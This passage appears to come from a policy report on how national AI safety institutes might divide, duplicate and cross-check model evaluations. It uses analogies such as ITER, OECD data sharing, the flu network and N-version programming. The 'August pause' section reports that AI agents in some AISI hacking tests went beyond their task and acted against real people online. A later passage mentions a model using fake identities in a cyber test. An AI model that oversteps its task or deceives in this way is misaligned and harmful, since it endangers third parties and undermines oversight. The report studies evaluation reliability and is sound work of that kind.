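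ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which the fusion reaction takes place, consists of nine sectors welded together. Europe makes five and Korea makes four. Korea originally had only two, but in 2016 the members moved two more there from Europe. According to World Nuclear News' *Europe completes manufacture of second ITER vessel sector*, Korea finished all four before Europe finished its second. Having two manufacturers let the project shift work from the slower one to the faster one.

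Making ITER's vacuum vessel sectors in both Korea and Europe didn't protect the project against a shared fault. ITER's *Vacuum vessel repair* says that the Korean and European factories used the same welding techniques, and all nine sectors deviated from the design to some degree. The errors were on the edges where the sectors have to meet. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in January 2023 engineers had to lift out an installed module as tall as a five-storey building. Engineers also found defects in the thermal shields, another major component.

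ITER's leaders gave up on the 2016 schedule. In the annual report for 2023, the chair of ITER's council blamed the delay on the pandemic's effect on supplies, late delivery of parts that nobody had made before, trouble assembling them, and the faults in the vessel and the shields. Three of these four causes concern the parts or how they fit together. But any team building the first reactor of this size would have had some of these problems, so the list can't show how much of the delay came from dividing the work.

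The effect on cost is even harder to see. ITER (2025) records contributions in its own unit of account rather than in money, so the figures don't show what each member spent. They do show that all seven members, including Russia, were still contributing in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### One chemical test for many countries

Governments want safety data on new pesticides and industrial chemicals. Without an agreement, a company might have to repeat the same animal tests for each country. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, a government must accept results from another member country if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its rules for good laboratory practice. Each government still makes its own decision about the chemical.

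OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's chemicals work saves more than €309 million a year. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* breaks this down as €317.9 million in savings minus €8.8 million in costs, and reports that laboratories need 32,702 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals. An earlier OECD estimate, based on data from 2006 to 2008, was €177 million a year.

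These figures come from surveys of governments and companies that use the system. They include savings from other OECD work, such as computer predictions that replace some tests, so the savings from accepting one another's data alone are smaller. Even if the OECD overstated the total savings fivefold, they would still be about seven times the costs.

Governments rely on inspections more than on repeating tests. The OECD's laboratory rules cover matters such as how staff calibrate equipment, handle animals and archive results. Each country inspects its own laboratories, and under the scheme described in the OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring*, evaluators visit each country to assess its inspection programme. These checks can reveal a careless laboratory or a lax inspector, but not a type of harm that the agreed test doesn't measure, which every country using that test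 would miss.

AI institutes could adopt a similar system and accept one another's scores and transcripts without accepting the conclusions drawn from them. Japan's institute, for example, could use British test data and still decide for itself whether a model was dangerous.

### Many flu laboratories, seven reference centres

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a flu network whose laboratories divide the collection of samples but overlap in analysing them. Laboratories in more than 130 countries collect viruses from patients and send them to seven larger ones, according to Michigan Public's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026). These reference centres are in Australia, China, Japan, Russia, the UK and the US. Twice a year their scientists meet other experts to compare results and recommend which strains the next vaccines should contain. Regulators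 and vaccine makers around the world use this advice.

In January 2025 the US government announced it would leave the WHO. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped replying to the WHO after 24 January and stopped sending flu data through the usual channels. American officials still reported human infections with new flu viruses. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that criticised the withdrawal, warned that any delay in choosing vaccine strains could affect American supplies, because manufacturers have a tight timetable.

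The US break with the WHO was only partial. ASCP's *CDC, FDA Participate In WHO Meeting To Discuss Flu Vaccines* (2025) reported that both agencies took part in that February's meeting after all. A year later, after the withdrawal was complete, American representatives joined remotely. In February 2026 Maria Van Kerkhove, a senior WHO official, described "a slight dip" in the flow of virus samples after funding problems, and said that shipments had resumed. In April WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026) still counted the US among the countries with reference centres and named three new or planned centres, in Senegal, South Africa and Hong Kong. The WHO issued its latest vaccine advice on 25 September (*Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition*, 2026).

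So the network has kept working, but it hasn't had to do without the American laboratories for long. If those laboratories stopped contributing, the other reference centres could probably take over much of their analysis, but they couldn't replace the virus samples from American patients, which only US laboratories collect.

### What made division work

In all four cases, the members agreed on a standard, had some way of checking whether people met it, and would have lost the benefits of taking part if they left.

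| Project | Agreed standard | Who checks | What members gain by staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | One error in 10,000 bases | Other centres, on samples | A place in the project and its funding |
| ITER | A common design | Engineers who measure the parts | Industrial experience and a share in the reactor |
| Chemical tests | Test guidelines and laboratory rules | National inspectors, whom OECD evaluators assess | Fewer repeated tests |
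| Flu network | Shared laboratory protocols and materials | Several reference centres | Data for choosing vaccines |

AI safety institutes have some of these conditions and lack others. The genome scientists also had the advantage of knowing what the finished whole would look like. Every stretch of DNA had a place, so anyone could see which parts were missing. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI model could be dangerous, so a government that combines one institute's report on hacking with another's on biological weapons may still miss a third danger. Alignment research is harder to divide, because nobody knows what a solution would consist of.

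The institutes have only the start of a common standard. The genome centres set an acceptable error rate, but the institutes' joint guide, which covers automated tests, does not. Such a rate would be hard to set. The Stanford team could settle the right answer by sequencing the same DNA again, but when two institutes both fail to find a dangerous ability in a model, it may still be there.

No outside body inspects the institutes' work. This may be the easiest gap to fill, because an inspector could check, without seeing secret material, whether an institute keeps full logs, runs each task several times and has someone read the transcripts. As with chemical laboratories, inspection would catch careless work but not a badly chosen test. Institutes that share software could also make the same mistakes, as two manufacturers of the ITER vessel did when they used the same technique.

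The institutes share tools, guidance and some results, but they can't openly release data from their most sensitive tests as the genome project released its data. Grant-funded research on safety methods is closer to the genome project, so AISI and its partners could make early release of data a condition of their grants, as the Wellcome Trust did in 1996.

The institutes also have less reason to keep cooperating. The genome project's two main funders could threaten to exclude a country, and American flu experts kept coming to meetings partly because their own vaccines depend on the data. The Network has no similar leverage over its members. Its main joint products so far are guides and test reports, most of them public, and the US lost no access to them by staying out of the July 2025 exercise.

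## How independent would overlapping institutes be?

A second institute can catch the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Statisticians measure this overlap as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the two institutes' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together.

Suppose n institutes measure the same thing equally well, and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of a smaller number of fully independent institutes:

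effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula for the effective number of independent institutes comes from survey statistics. When n institutes average their results, independent errors partly cancel, leaving 1/n of a single result's variance (the usual measure of spread). If their errors have correlation ρ, the shared part doesn't cancel and adds (n − 1)ρ/n, for a total of (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is the reciprocal of this total.

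| Institutes | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Most that any number can reach | No limit | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Ten institutes count as about five independent ones if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.1, and as fewer than two if it is 0.5. Two institutes at ρ = 0.1 are worth exactly as much as ten at ρ = 0.5, so making two institutes work differently enough to lower ρ from 0.5 to 0.1 helps as much as funding eight more at 0.5. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes a plain average only if everyone's errors vary by the same amount. If one of two institutes is much weaker, averaging their results can be worse than trusting the better one.

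Many test results are a yes or a no, which can't usefully be averaged. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the matching formula for these results. If two institutes each miss a share p of dangerous models and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). In the earlier example, where each test missed 20 percent, both institutes miss 4 dangerous models in 100 if their errors are independent, about 6 at ρ = 0.1 and 12 at ρ = 0.5. The case where B copied A's result half the time is equivalent to ρ = 0.5.

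Nobody has measured ρ for AI safety institutes. The best evidence on how often separate teams go wrong together comes from software engineering.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions at once and use the majority result, a method called N-version programming. Engineers estimated its reliability by assuming that the teams' mistakes would be independent. Airbus used two different programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

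Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students at two American universities and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a reference program.

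Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and the common ones turned up at both universities. For example, the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes on the same parts. Evaluations have hard parts too, such as working out whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the instructions were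 unclear.

### The argument over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the finding. They said Knight and Leveson had used a casual classroom process, and a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, six teams made 82 faults before their programs were accepted, and only one pair of faults was identical.

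Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group hadn't published how often that happened. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification had prescribed so much of the design that the programs were nearly the same. Their own was six pages long and left the method to the students.

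The data favour Knight and Leveson. A NASA project with four universities produced 20 programs, and these also failed together more often than they would have by chance. But years later Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, and Lyu had been one of the critics.

Redundancy still greatly improved reliability. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a majority vote among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, and in the NASA project from 0.006 to 0.0002. But if Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently, the vote would have cut the rate to about 0.000001, less than one-thirtieth of the actual rate.

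The assumption of independence is hard to check when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't establish independence at the reliability life-critical systems need. Institutes that look for rare dangers have the same problem, because they will see very few joint mistakes.

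### What the institutes share

Knight and Leveson's students had only the specification, the language and perhaps some textbooks in common. The institutes have more in common than that.

| What institutes share | How it could mislead all of them | What could expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Software, such as Inspect | A bug marks correct answers as wrong | A scorer that another team writes from scratch |
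| Public benchmarks | The answer key has errors, or the model saw the questions in training | New tasks that one institute keeps private |
| Access on the developer's terms | The company gives every tester a weakened version | A repeat on the model the public uses |
| A small pool of staff | Nobody thinks of an attack that their field doesn't teach | Outsiders, such as working criminal investigators |
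| Common guidance | Everyone picks the same settings | One institute that departs from the guide on purpose |
| AI judges | The judge accepts harmful answers that carry a warning | Human markers |

Some of this similarity comes from how governments set up the institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain often helped other countries set up theirs. They also want Inspect to become the industry standard, partly so that British firms can hire people already trained on it. But staff who learned the same tool may also have learned the same habits.

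Institutes can each write their own tasks, but they all depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model. The two neutrino teams at Gran Sasso also both relied on CERN's beam, but the second team's check still worked because the error did not come from the beam.

### Comparable or independent?

If two institutes use different tasks, they can't tell whether a gap between their scores comes from a mistake or a difference in difficulty. Shared methods remove that confusion, but a fault in them, like the misnamed file in one of the 2025 hacking puzzles, affects every institute that uses them.

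Which effect matters more depends on how good the shared method is. Suppose two institutes with their own tools each miss 20 percent of dangerous models, with ρ = 0.1. If they pool their effort in one better tool, each might miss only 10 percent, but ρ might rise to 0.5. By the formula, both institutes would miss about the same number of dangerous models either way, 5.6 in 100 with separate tools and 5.5 with the shared one. If the shared tool is no better than the separate ones, the rise in ρ to 0.5 more than doubles the joint misses, to 12 in 100.

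With separate tools, the institutes disagree about 29 of the 100 dangerous models, and with the better common tool they disagree about 9. Each disagreement takes time to investigate, but it also shows that at least one test gave the wrong result.

This suggests sharing what one good team can get right for everyone, such as software for starting a test machine and saving its logs. More users will also find the bugs in that software sooner. It also suggests keeping tasks, prompts and judgements about what counts as dangerous separate, because nobody yet knows the best approach to them and a shared one could easily be poor.

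### AI programmers make the same mistakes

Institutes that share none of their own tools could still become more alike by using the same AI models. Researchers already use models to write code, grade answers and propose experiments, and a few companies make the best ones.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 test cases. On the million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

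Most of the errors came from two conditions about circles. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which isn't always the same. Tools from different companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages.

Majority votes among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Most of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times, so voting did much less to reduce the mistakes that many programs shared. A second institute should likewise be better at catching a partner's unusual mistakes, like the scoring error in the 2024 pilot, than misunderstandings that are common in the field.

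### How often different models agree on a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

| Set of models | Same wrong answer | If they guessed at random |
|---|---|---|
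| 71 models, 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Institutes that all use the best model available may therefore make similar mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although nobody had publicly announced a link between them.

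*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated ρ directly. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges of the same quality. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

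*SynthAVE* (2026) measured the correlation among AI judges of product data for online shops. Gorbett and colleagues used true and false statements and analyzed the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used estimates of quantities.

| Task | ρ, same family of models | ρ, different families | Two models from different families count as |
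|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.4 |
| Product data | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| True and false statements | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1.6 |
| Estimates | 0.91 (same model twice) | 0.59 (any two models) | 1.3 |

Errors in the answer key may explain part of the correlation, because they can make two correct models both look wrong. In the study of estimates, removing the suspect answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5 percent, so bad keys weren't the main cause there. The tasks are far simpler than evaluating a dangerous ability, and two institutes that use the same model still have different people in charge. These figures are better read as a warning about AI judges than as an estimate of ρ for whole institutes.

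### When everyone asks the same AI for advice

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated what happens when a research community relies on one AI system. In their model, 100 researchers each have a plan of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on several of the others. A researcher can judge only some of the choices and can copy a more successful neighbour. Researchers with AI can also ask it about ten choices, and it always recommends what the researcher doing best at that moment has chosen.

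Fazelpour and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. Researchers with AI had plans that were on average 25 percent less varied than those of researchers without it. They still got better results if they consulted the AI in moderation and its ten choices had little to do with the other ten. When the two sets of choices depended strongly on each other, the advice helped little, and heavy use did harm.

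The effect of AI also depended on the researchers' skill. Those who could judge only 5 of the 20 choices ended up slightly better off with AI. Those who could judge 15 got ahead early but often finished worse off than they would have without it, because everyone settled on the same plan too soon, as Zollman's doctors did. By analogy, a small institute might gain from getting the same advice as every other institute, while large institutes would lose some of the variety that makes them useful to each other.

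Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the AI recommended the settings of a random researcher from the top tenth, which helped only on problems that divide neatly into parts. In the other, it recommended the single best change to each researcher's plan, which helped on most kinds of problem. But the simulated AI nearly always identified the best change, which no real system does.

Real models can keep giving the same answer even when many would be correct. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, but the models gave Euclid's every time. Stronger prompting produced more variety, but a large gap remained.

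### Variety by design

In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) describe organising about ten thousand AI research agents to keep their work varied. Some lead agents propose unusual work, and others extend promising results. A third group, the skeptics, tries to refute other agents' findings and never exchanges messages with the agents it checks. Independent reviewers decide which proposals get computing time.

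In one case, an agent lab reported a cheaper way to train language models. A second lab, uninvolved in the original work, rebuilt the whole training process and found an advantage more than twice as large. Other labs tested the claim independently and reached different answers, and the question remains open. Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared this arrangement with an unorganised population that has the same computing budget, so their rules may explain less of the variety than they hope. The disagreement is still informative, because labs that started from the same code might have agreed.

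### Making institutes less alike

Switching to a different AI model is probably the easiest change, but it does little by itself. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. About half of these shared mistakes would happen even if the two models' errors were independent, so reducing the correlation does not prevent them.

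Brand names are also a poor guide to independence. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation of any pair in Kohli's panel, 0.60, but their correlation was only 0.12 in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covered 62 different tasks. An institute that wants a second model as a check would have to measure the correlation on its own kind of task. It could also use human annotators. Kohli estimated that ten of them count as four to six independent ones, about twice as many as the nine AI judges do.

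Writing code separately helps guard against bugs, but the programs Knight and Leveson's students wrote independently still failed on some of the same inputs. Knight and Leveson thought the specifications would have to be independent too. For institutes A and B, this would mean agreeing only on the question and each designing its own tasks and scoring.

Like the students at the two universities, who didn't confer, teams under blind protocols can't adjust their answers to match, but they can still share assumptions they held before they started.

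Institutes can't calculate ρ from ordinary tests because they don't know which models are dangerous. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this problem for AI judges by showing two judges both a statement and its opposite, since a judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. This method catches only contradictions, so it misses cases where both judges confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

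Institutes could learn more about their independence by testing models with known hidden abilities. A developer or a third institute could train some models to have a hidden ability, mix them with harmless ones, and send them to A and B without saying which is which. Suppose 50 of the models have the ability and each institute misses ten of them. If their errors are independent, A and B should miss about two of the same models, and at ρ = 0.5 about six. A sample of 50 would give only a rough estimate, but it would be enough to tell whether the institutes mostly make the same errors.

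## What happens when an institute loses access to models or stops testing?

A second institute may also be able to test a new model when the first can't, and for that purpose it matters less whether the two would make the same mistakes. In 2026 the British institute, AISI, and the American centre each stopped doing part of their work, and the US government cut foreigners off from some American models.

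| What stopped | When in 2026 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign access to two Anthropic models | Mid-June to early July | US export controls |
| The American centre's public reports on leading models | From June | Reported instruction from the US administration |
| AISI's highest-risk cyber tests | August and September | AI agents acted beyond their task during a test |
| AISI's early access to some new American models | September to about 11 October | Reported White House request |

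### The August pause

AISI tests AI agents with open internet access and some safety filters switched off to see what an attacker could do with the agents. In mid-2026 it ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

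AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, several of its teams tightened controls on internet access, set up real-time monitoring and reassessed how they design the tests. On 1 October AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluations.

The UK ran all the hacking tests in the Network's February 2025 exercise. If the members had made that division of labour permanent, none of them would have had a high-risk cyber test during the UK's pause of about two months. During that pause, OpenAI released Astra, which it rates as having "critical" cybersecurity capability. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that AISI did test Astra, presumably without the paused evaluations.

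Australia and the EU had run hacking tests with the UK in July 2025, so they would have had some experience to build on. But those tests used self-contained puzzles, which are much easier to run safely than tests on the open internet. That experience would have prepared them for only part of AISI's work.

The incident also counts against redundancy. AISI described it as one of several across the sector in which agents did things during evaluations that their operators hadn't intended. If two institutes run the same risky test the same way, they double the chances of harming someone, and both may have to stop when the flaw is discovered. A second institute that kept its agents on a closed network could have continued testing, though it would have learned less about what they do with internet access.

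### The White House request

The dispute over access began on 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to vetted American organisations. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that AISI had not received the model for testing, although similar American bodies had. It was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before a release. The UK Cabinet Office responded that AISI was still working closely with industry partners, including Anthropic.

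On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports what each side said. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models. The official justified the request by saying "they're American companies", and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

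The request was only to wait, but if a company releases a model as soon as the Americans finish with it, the British have no time for a pre-deployment test. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before Politico's report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test the new models.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the change followed private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives for President Trump and two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).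 Most of what is public about the dispute therefore comes from unnamed officials talking to newspapers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released 40 days before the *Telegraph* reported the reversal. AISI tested Astra in early September, so the policy may have been looser than the American official suggested, or the Americans may have finished reviewing Astra by then.

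### Washington controls the supply

The US government had already limited who could use new models in the summer before the September request. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The British government asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). By 1 July the US government had decided to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

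OpenAI also restricted the release of a new model in late June at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Meanwhile, officials were working on a more regular arrangement. An executive order of 2 June had told them to design a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models before wide release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they finished it by the deadline. Under the framework, the government invites companies to take part but cannot compel them.

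These arrangements make American testers the most likely to see a new model early. The case for other governments to rely on them is weaker because the administration had reportedly told the American centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributed the instruction to the *Wall Street Journal*. In September, American bodies had Mythos 5.1 but the American centre wasn't publishing, and AISI, which does publish, didn't have the model. A smaller member such as Kenya would have had to hope for a private briefing.

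### New names and new priorities

An institute can also stop covering a subject because its government loses interest. The British institute's 2023 plan covered both safety and security, according to the UK government. In February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. The institute still lists alignment and control among its research areas, so the new name didn't end that work. The American centre also dropped "Safety" from its name in June 2025, when it received its new brief on standards and security.

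Governments can make such changes quickly because neither body has its own law. AISI is a directorate of a government department. In the US, a bill to establish the centre in law had passed only a House committee by June 2026. Britain also changed prime minister between its June request for an exemption and the September dispute.

Long-term funding is also uncertain for both institutes. A partner that closes its own biology team for five years can't be sure that either institute will still have a biology team at the end.

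A gradual change of priorities may be harder for partners to notice than a sudden stop. When AISI paused its cyber tests, it announced the pause. But an institute that moves half its biologists to another project may keep publishing occasional biology reports, and its partners may not learn for a year or two that it no longer tests every new model.

### Why governments want their own answers

Even if every institute were reliable, a government might not accept another country's findings in place of its own. Tests for national security risks rely partly on secret information, so a partner may receive the conclusion without the evidence behind it. AISI also doesn't declare models safe, so a government that relied on it would still have to work out what the findings mean for its own decisions.

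Adan and colleagues thought that institutes might also withhold details of a model's architecture, or the techniques they used to get the best performance from it. Rival countries could use these to build more powerful systems, and foreign companies could use them to compete with the model's developer. But without the techniques, a partner can't judge how far to trust a clean result. Adan and colleagues thought evaluation software was much safer to share. A government can therefore get its ally's tools more easily than the details behind its ally's results, which gives it a reason to run the tests itself.

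The American official's stated reason for the September request suggests another benefit of access that a report can't provide. A model that is good at hacking can also find weaknesses in a country's computer systems, so the government that gets it first can start repairing them first. Officials in Canberra would learn from a British report that hackers might soon use the model, but they couldn't use the report to find the weaknesses in Australian power stations. Governments want to use a dangerous cyber model themselves, and specialization only lets them know about it.

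The European AI Office needs its own evidence for legal reasons. Before the European Commission can fine a company under the AI Act, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. A secret British or American report would be of little use in that process, because the company would want to see the tests and the Commission couldn't show them. The Commission could treat the report as a tip and test the model itself, but it would need enough capable testers to do that, even if it normally relied on other institutes to find problems.

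### What a stand-in is worth

The earlier made-up example gives a rough idea of what a stand-in is worth. One model in ten has an ability that would cause £1 billion of harm, and £50 million of safeguards would prevent it. If nobody tests a model, the expected harm without safeguards is £100 million, so it makes sense to buy them. Institute A's test cuts the average cost of safeguards and missed dangers from £50 million to £28.5 million, so losing the test costs £21.5 million per model.

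If A misses one release in ten, an institute B that could always step in would save about £2 million per release on average. B would save about £10 million per release by checking A's clean results whenever A did test. B would be worth more as a checker than as a stand-in unless A missed more than a third of releases. B can do both, so it makes little sense to pay staff to wait for an emergency.

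These figures assume that someone buys the safeguards when there is no test. If companies instead release untested models without safeguards, losing the test costs £71.5 million, and the stand-in saves about £7 million per release. Missing one release in ten is plausible, since AISI was without its highest-risk cyber tests for about a sixth of 2026.

B is worth less if it tends to lose access when A does. The formula for two institutes' joint mistakes also works for joint interruptions. If each institute misses one release in ten and the interruptions are unrelated, B can step in nine times out of ten when A can't test. If the interruptions have a correlation of 0.5, B can step in less than half the time, and the saving falls from about £2 million to about £1 million per release.

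### A stand-in without access

Institutes that lose access to models are likely to lose it for the same reason, because nearly all the leading developers are American. The June export controls cut off foreign users of the two Anthropic models, so a French or Japanese institute could not have replaced the British one. Being in the developer's own country doesn't guarantee an institute access either. Parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 that month, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

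The European AI Office looks like the best stand-in, since it can demand access instead of asking for it. But the AI Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission would have had a weak claim to access. Its powers would be more useful if a company sold a model in Europe but stopped cooperating with AISI.

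An institute that has access can also cover for the others by sharing its results with them. The drawback, which Adan and colleagues raised, is that companies may then be less willing to give access. The September dispute provides little evidence of how serious this problem is, because the reported reason for withholding the models was a request from the US government. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that AISI had recently found Mythos 5 using fake identities in a cyber test. Anthropic has not connected that finding with its decision, and other companies were still giving AISI early access at the time.

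The worry is still reasonable, since AISI can't compel anyone to cooperate. A company that shows a model to AISI today deals with one government if the results are bad. If AISI had to share every result with the whole Network, the company would deal with ten members, including one that can fine it. It might then give AISI less time or a more limited version of the model, leaving every member with a worse test to rely on.

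The easiest way for institutes to protect themselves against losing access is to test models that anyone can download or buy, since these require no special agreement. Two or three institutes could keep cyber and biology tests ready and run them on each major public release. The results would come too late to influence the release, but they could show whether a model needs stronger safeguards. This approach would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which was never on general sale.

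## Which arrangements combine a division of labour with checking?

Institutes can divide subjects between them and still catch one another's mistakes if they agree in advance who checks what and who pays. They could assign a checker to each lead institute, regularly compare results, jointly fund rival approaches, pay outsiders to replicate findings, or do some of their work in a shared laboratory. Several of these arrangements already exist in part.

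### A lead institute and a checker

The members name a lead institute for each danger and a second one to check it. When a new model arrives, the lead runs its full set of tests, and the checker tests only for abilities that would change a release decision. The checker uses its own tasks and records its answer before it sees the lead's. The two then investigate any disagreement and send both results to the other governments. If checking takes a quarter of the effort of leading, checking four dangers requires one extra team.

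European medicines regulators have long worked in a similar way. When a company applies to sell a new medicine across the EU, a committee at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) appoints a national expert, the rapporteur, to lead the assessment. It usually appoints a second expert, the co-rapporteur, to assess the medicine as well.

In 2021 the agency made this check lighter to free up assessors for COVID-19 work, according to Palmi and Castelnovo's *Additional measures to allow experts to focus on COVID-19 activities*. For most new medicines whose assessment began that May or later, the co-rapporteur had 15 days to critique the rapporteur's report instead of writing a full assessment. The agency also dropped the separate peer reviewer. It made exceptions for COVID-19 products, advanced therapies such as gene treatments, and very complex applications. The agency called the changes temporary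 and said its evaluations would remain robust.

When staff are short, an AI checker could also start working from the lead's report instead of making its own full assessment, and this is the most likely way for the design to fail. Someone who starts from the lead's report can spot weak reasoning but is less likely to think of a test that the lead never ran. If the institutes have to cut back, the EMA's exceptions are a good model because they keep the full second assessment for the newest and hardest cases.

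Using two assessors also creates a lot of paperwork. EMA's *Revamp pilot report* describes assessors copying text from the company's documents and between templates. A project that began in 2022 aimed to reduce this copying. Copying from the company's documents also weakens the check, since both assessors may repeat the same mistake.

The EMA also has rules on who may lead an assessment. After court rulings and a recommendation from the European Ombudsman, it revised them so that the committee must consider whether a candidate previously coordinated scientific advice to the company whose medicine is being assessed. AI institutes would need a similar rule, because they advise developers on safeguards and then test those safeguards.

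The American and British AI safety institutes came close to this design in late 2024, when both tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, but neither was formally responsible for checking the other's work.

### Regular comparisons

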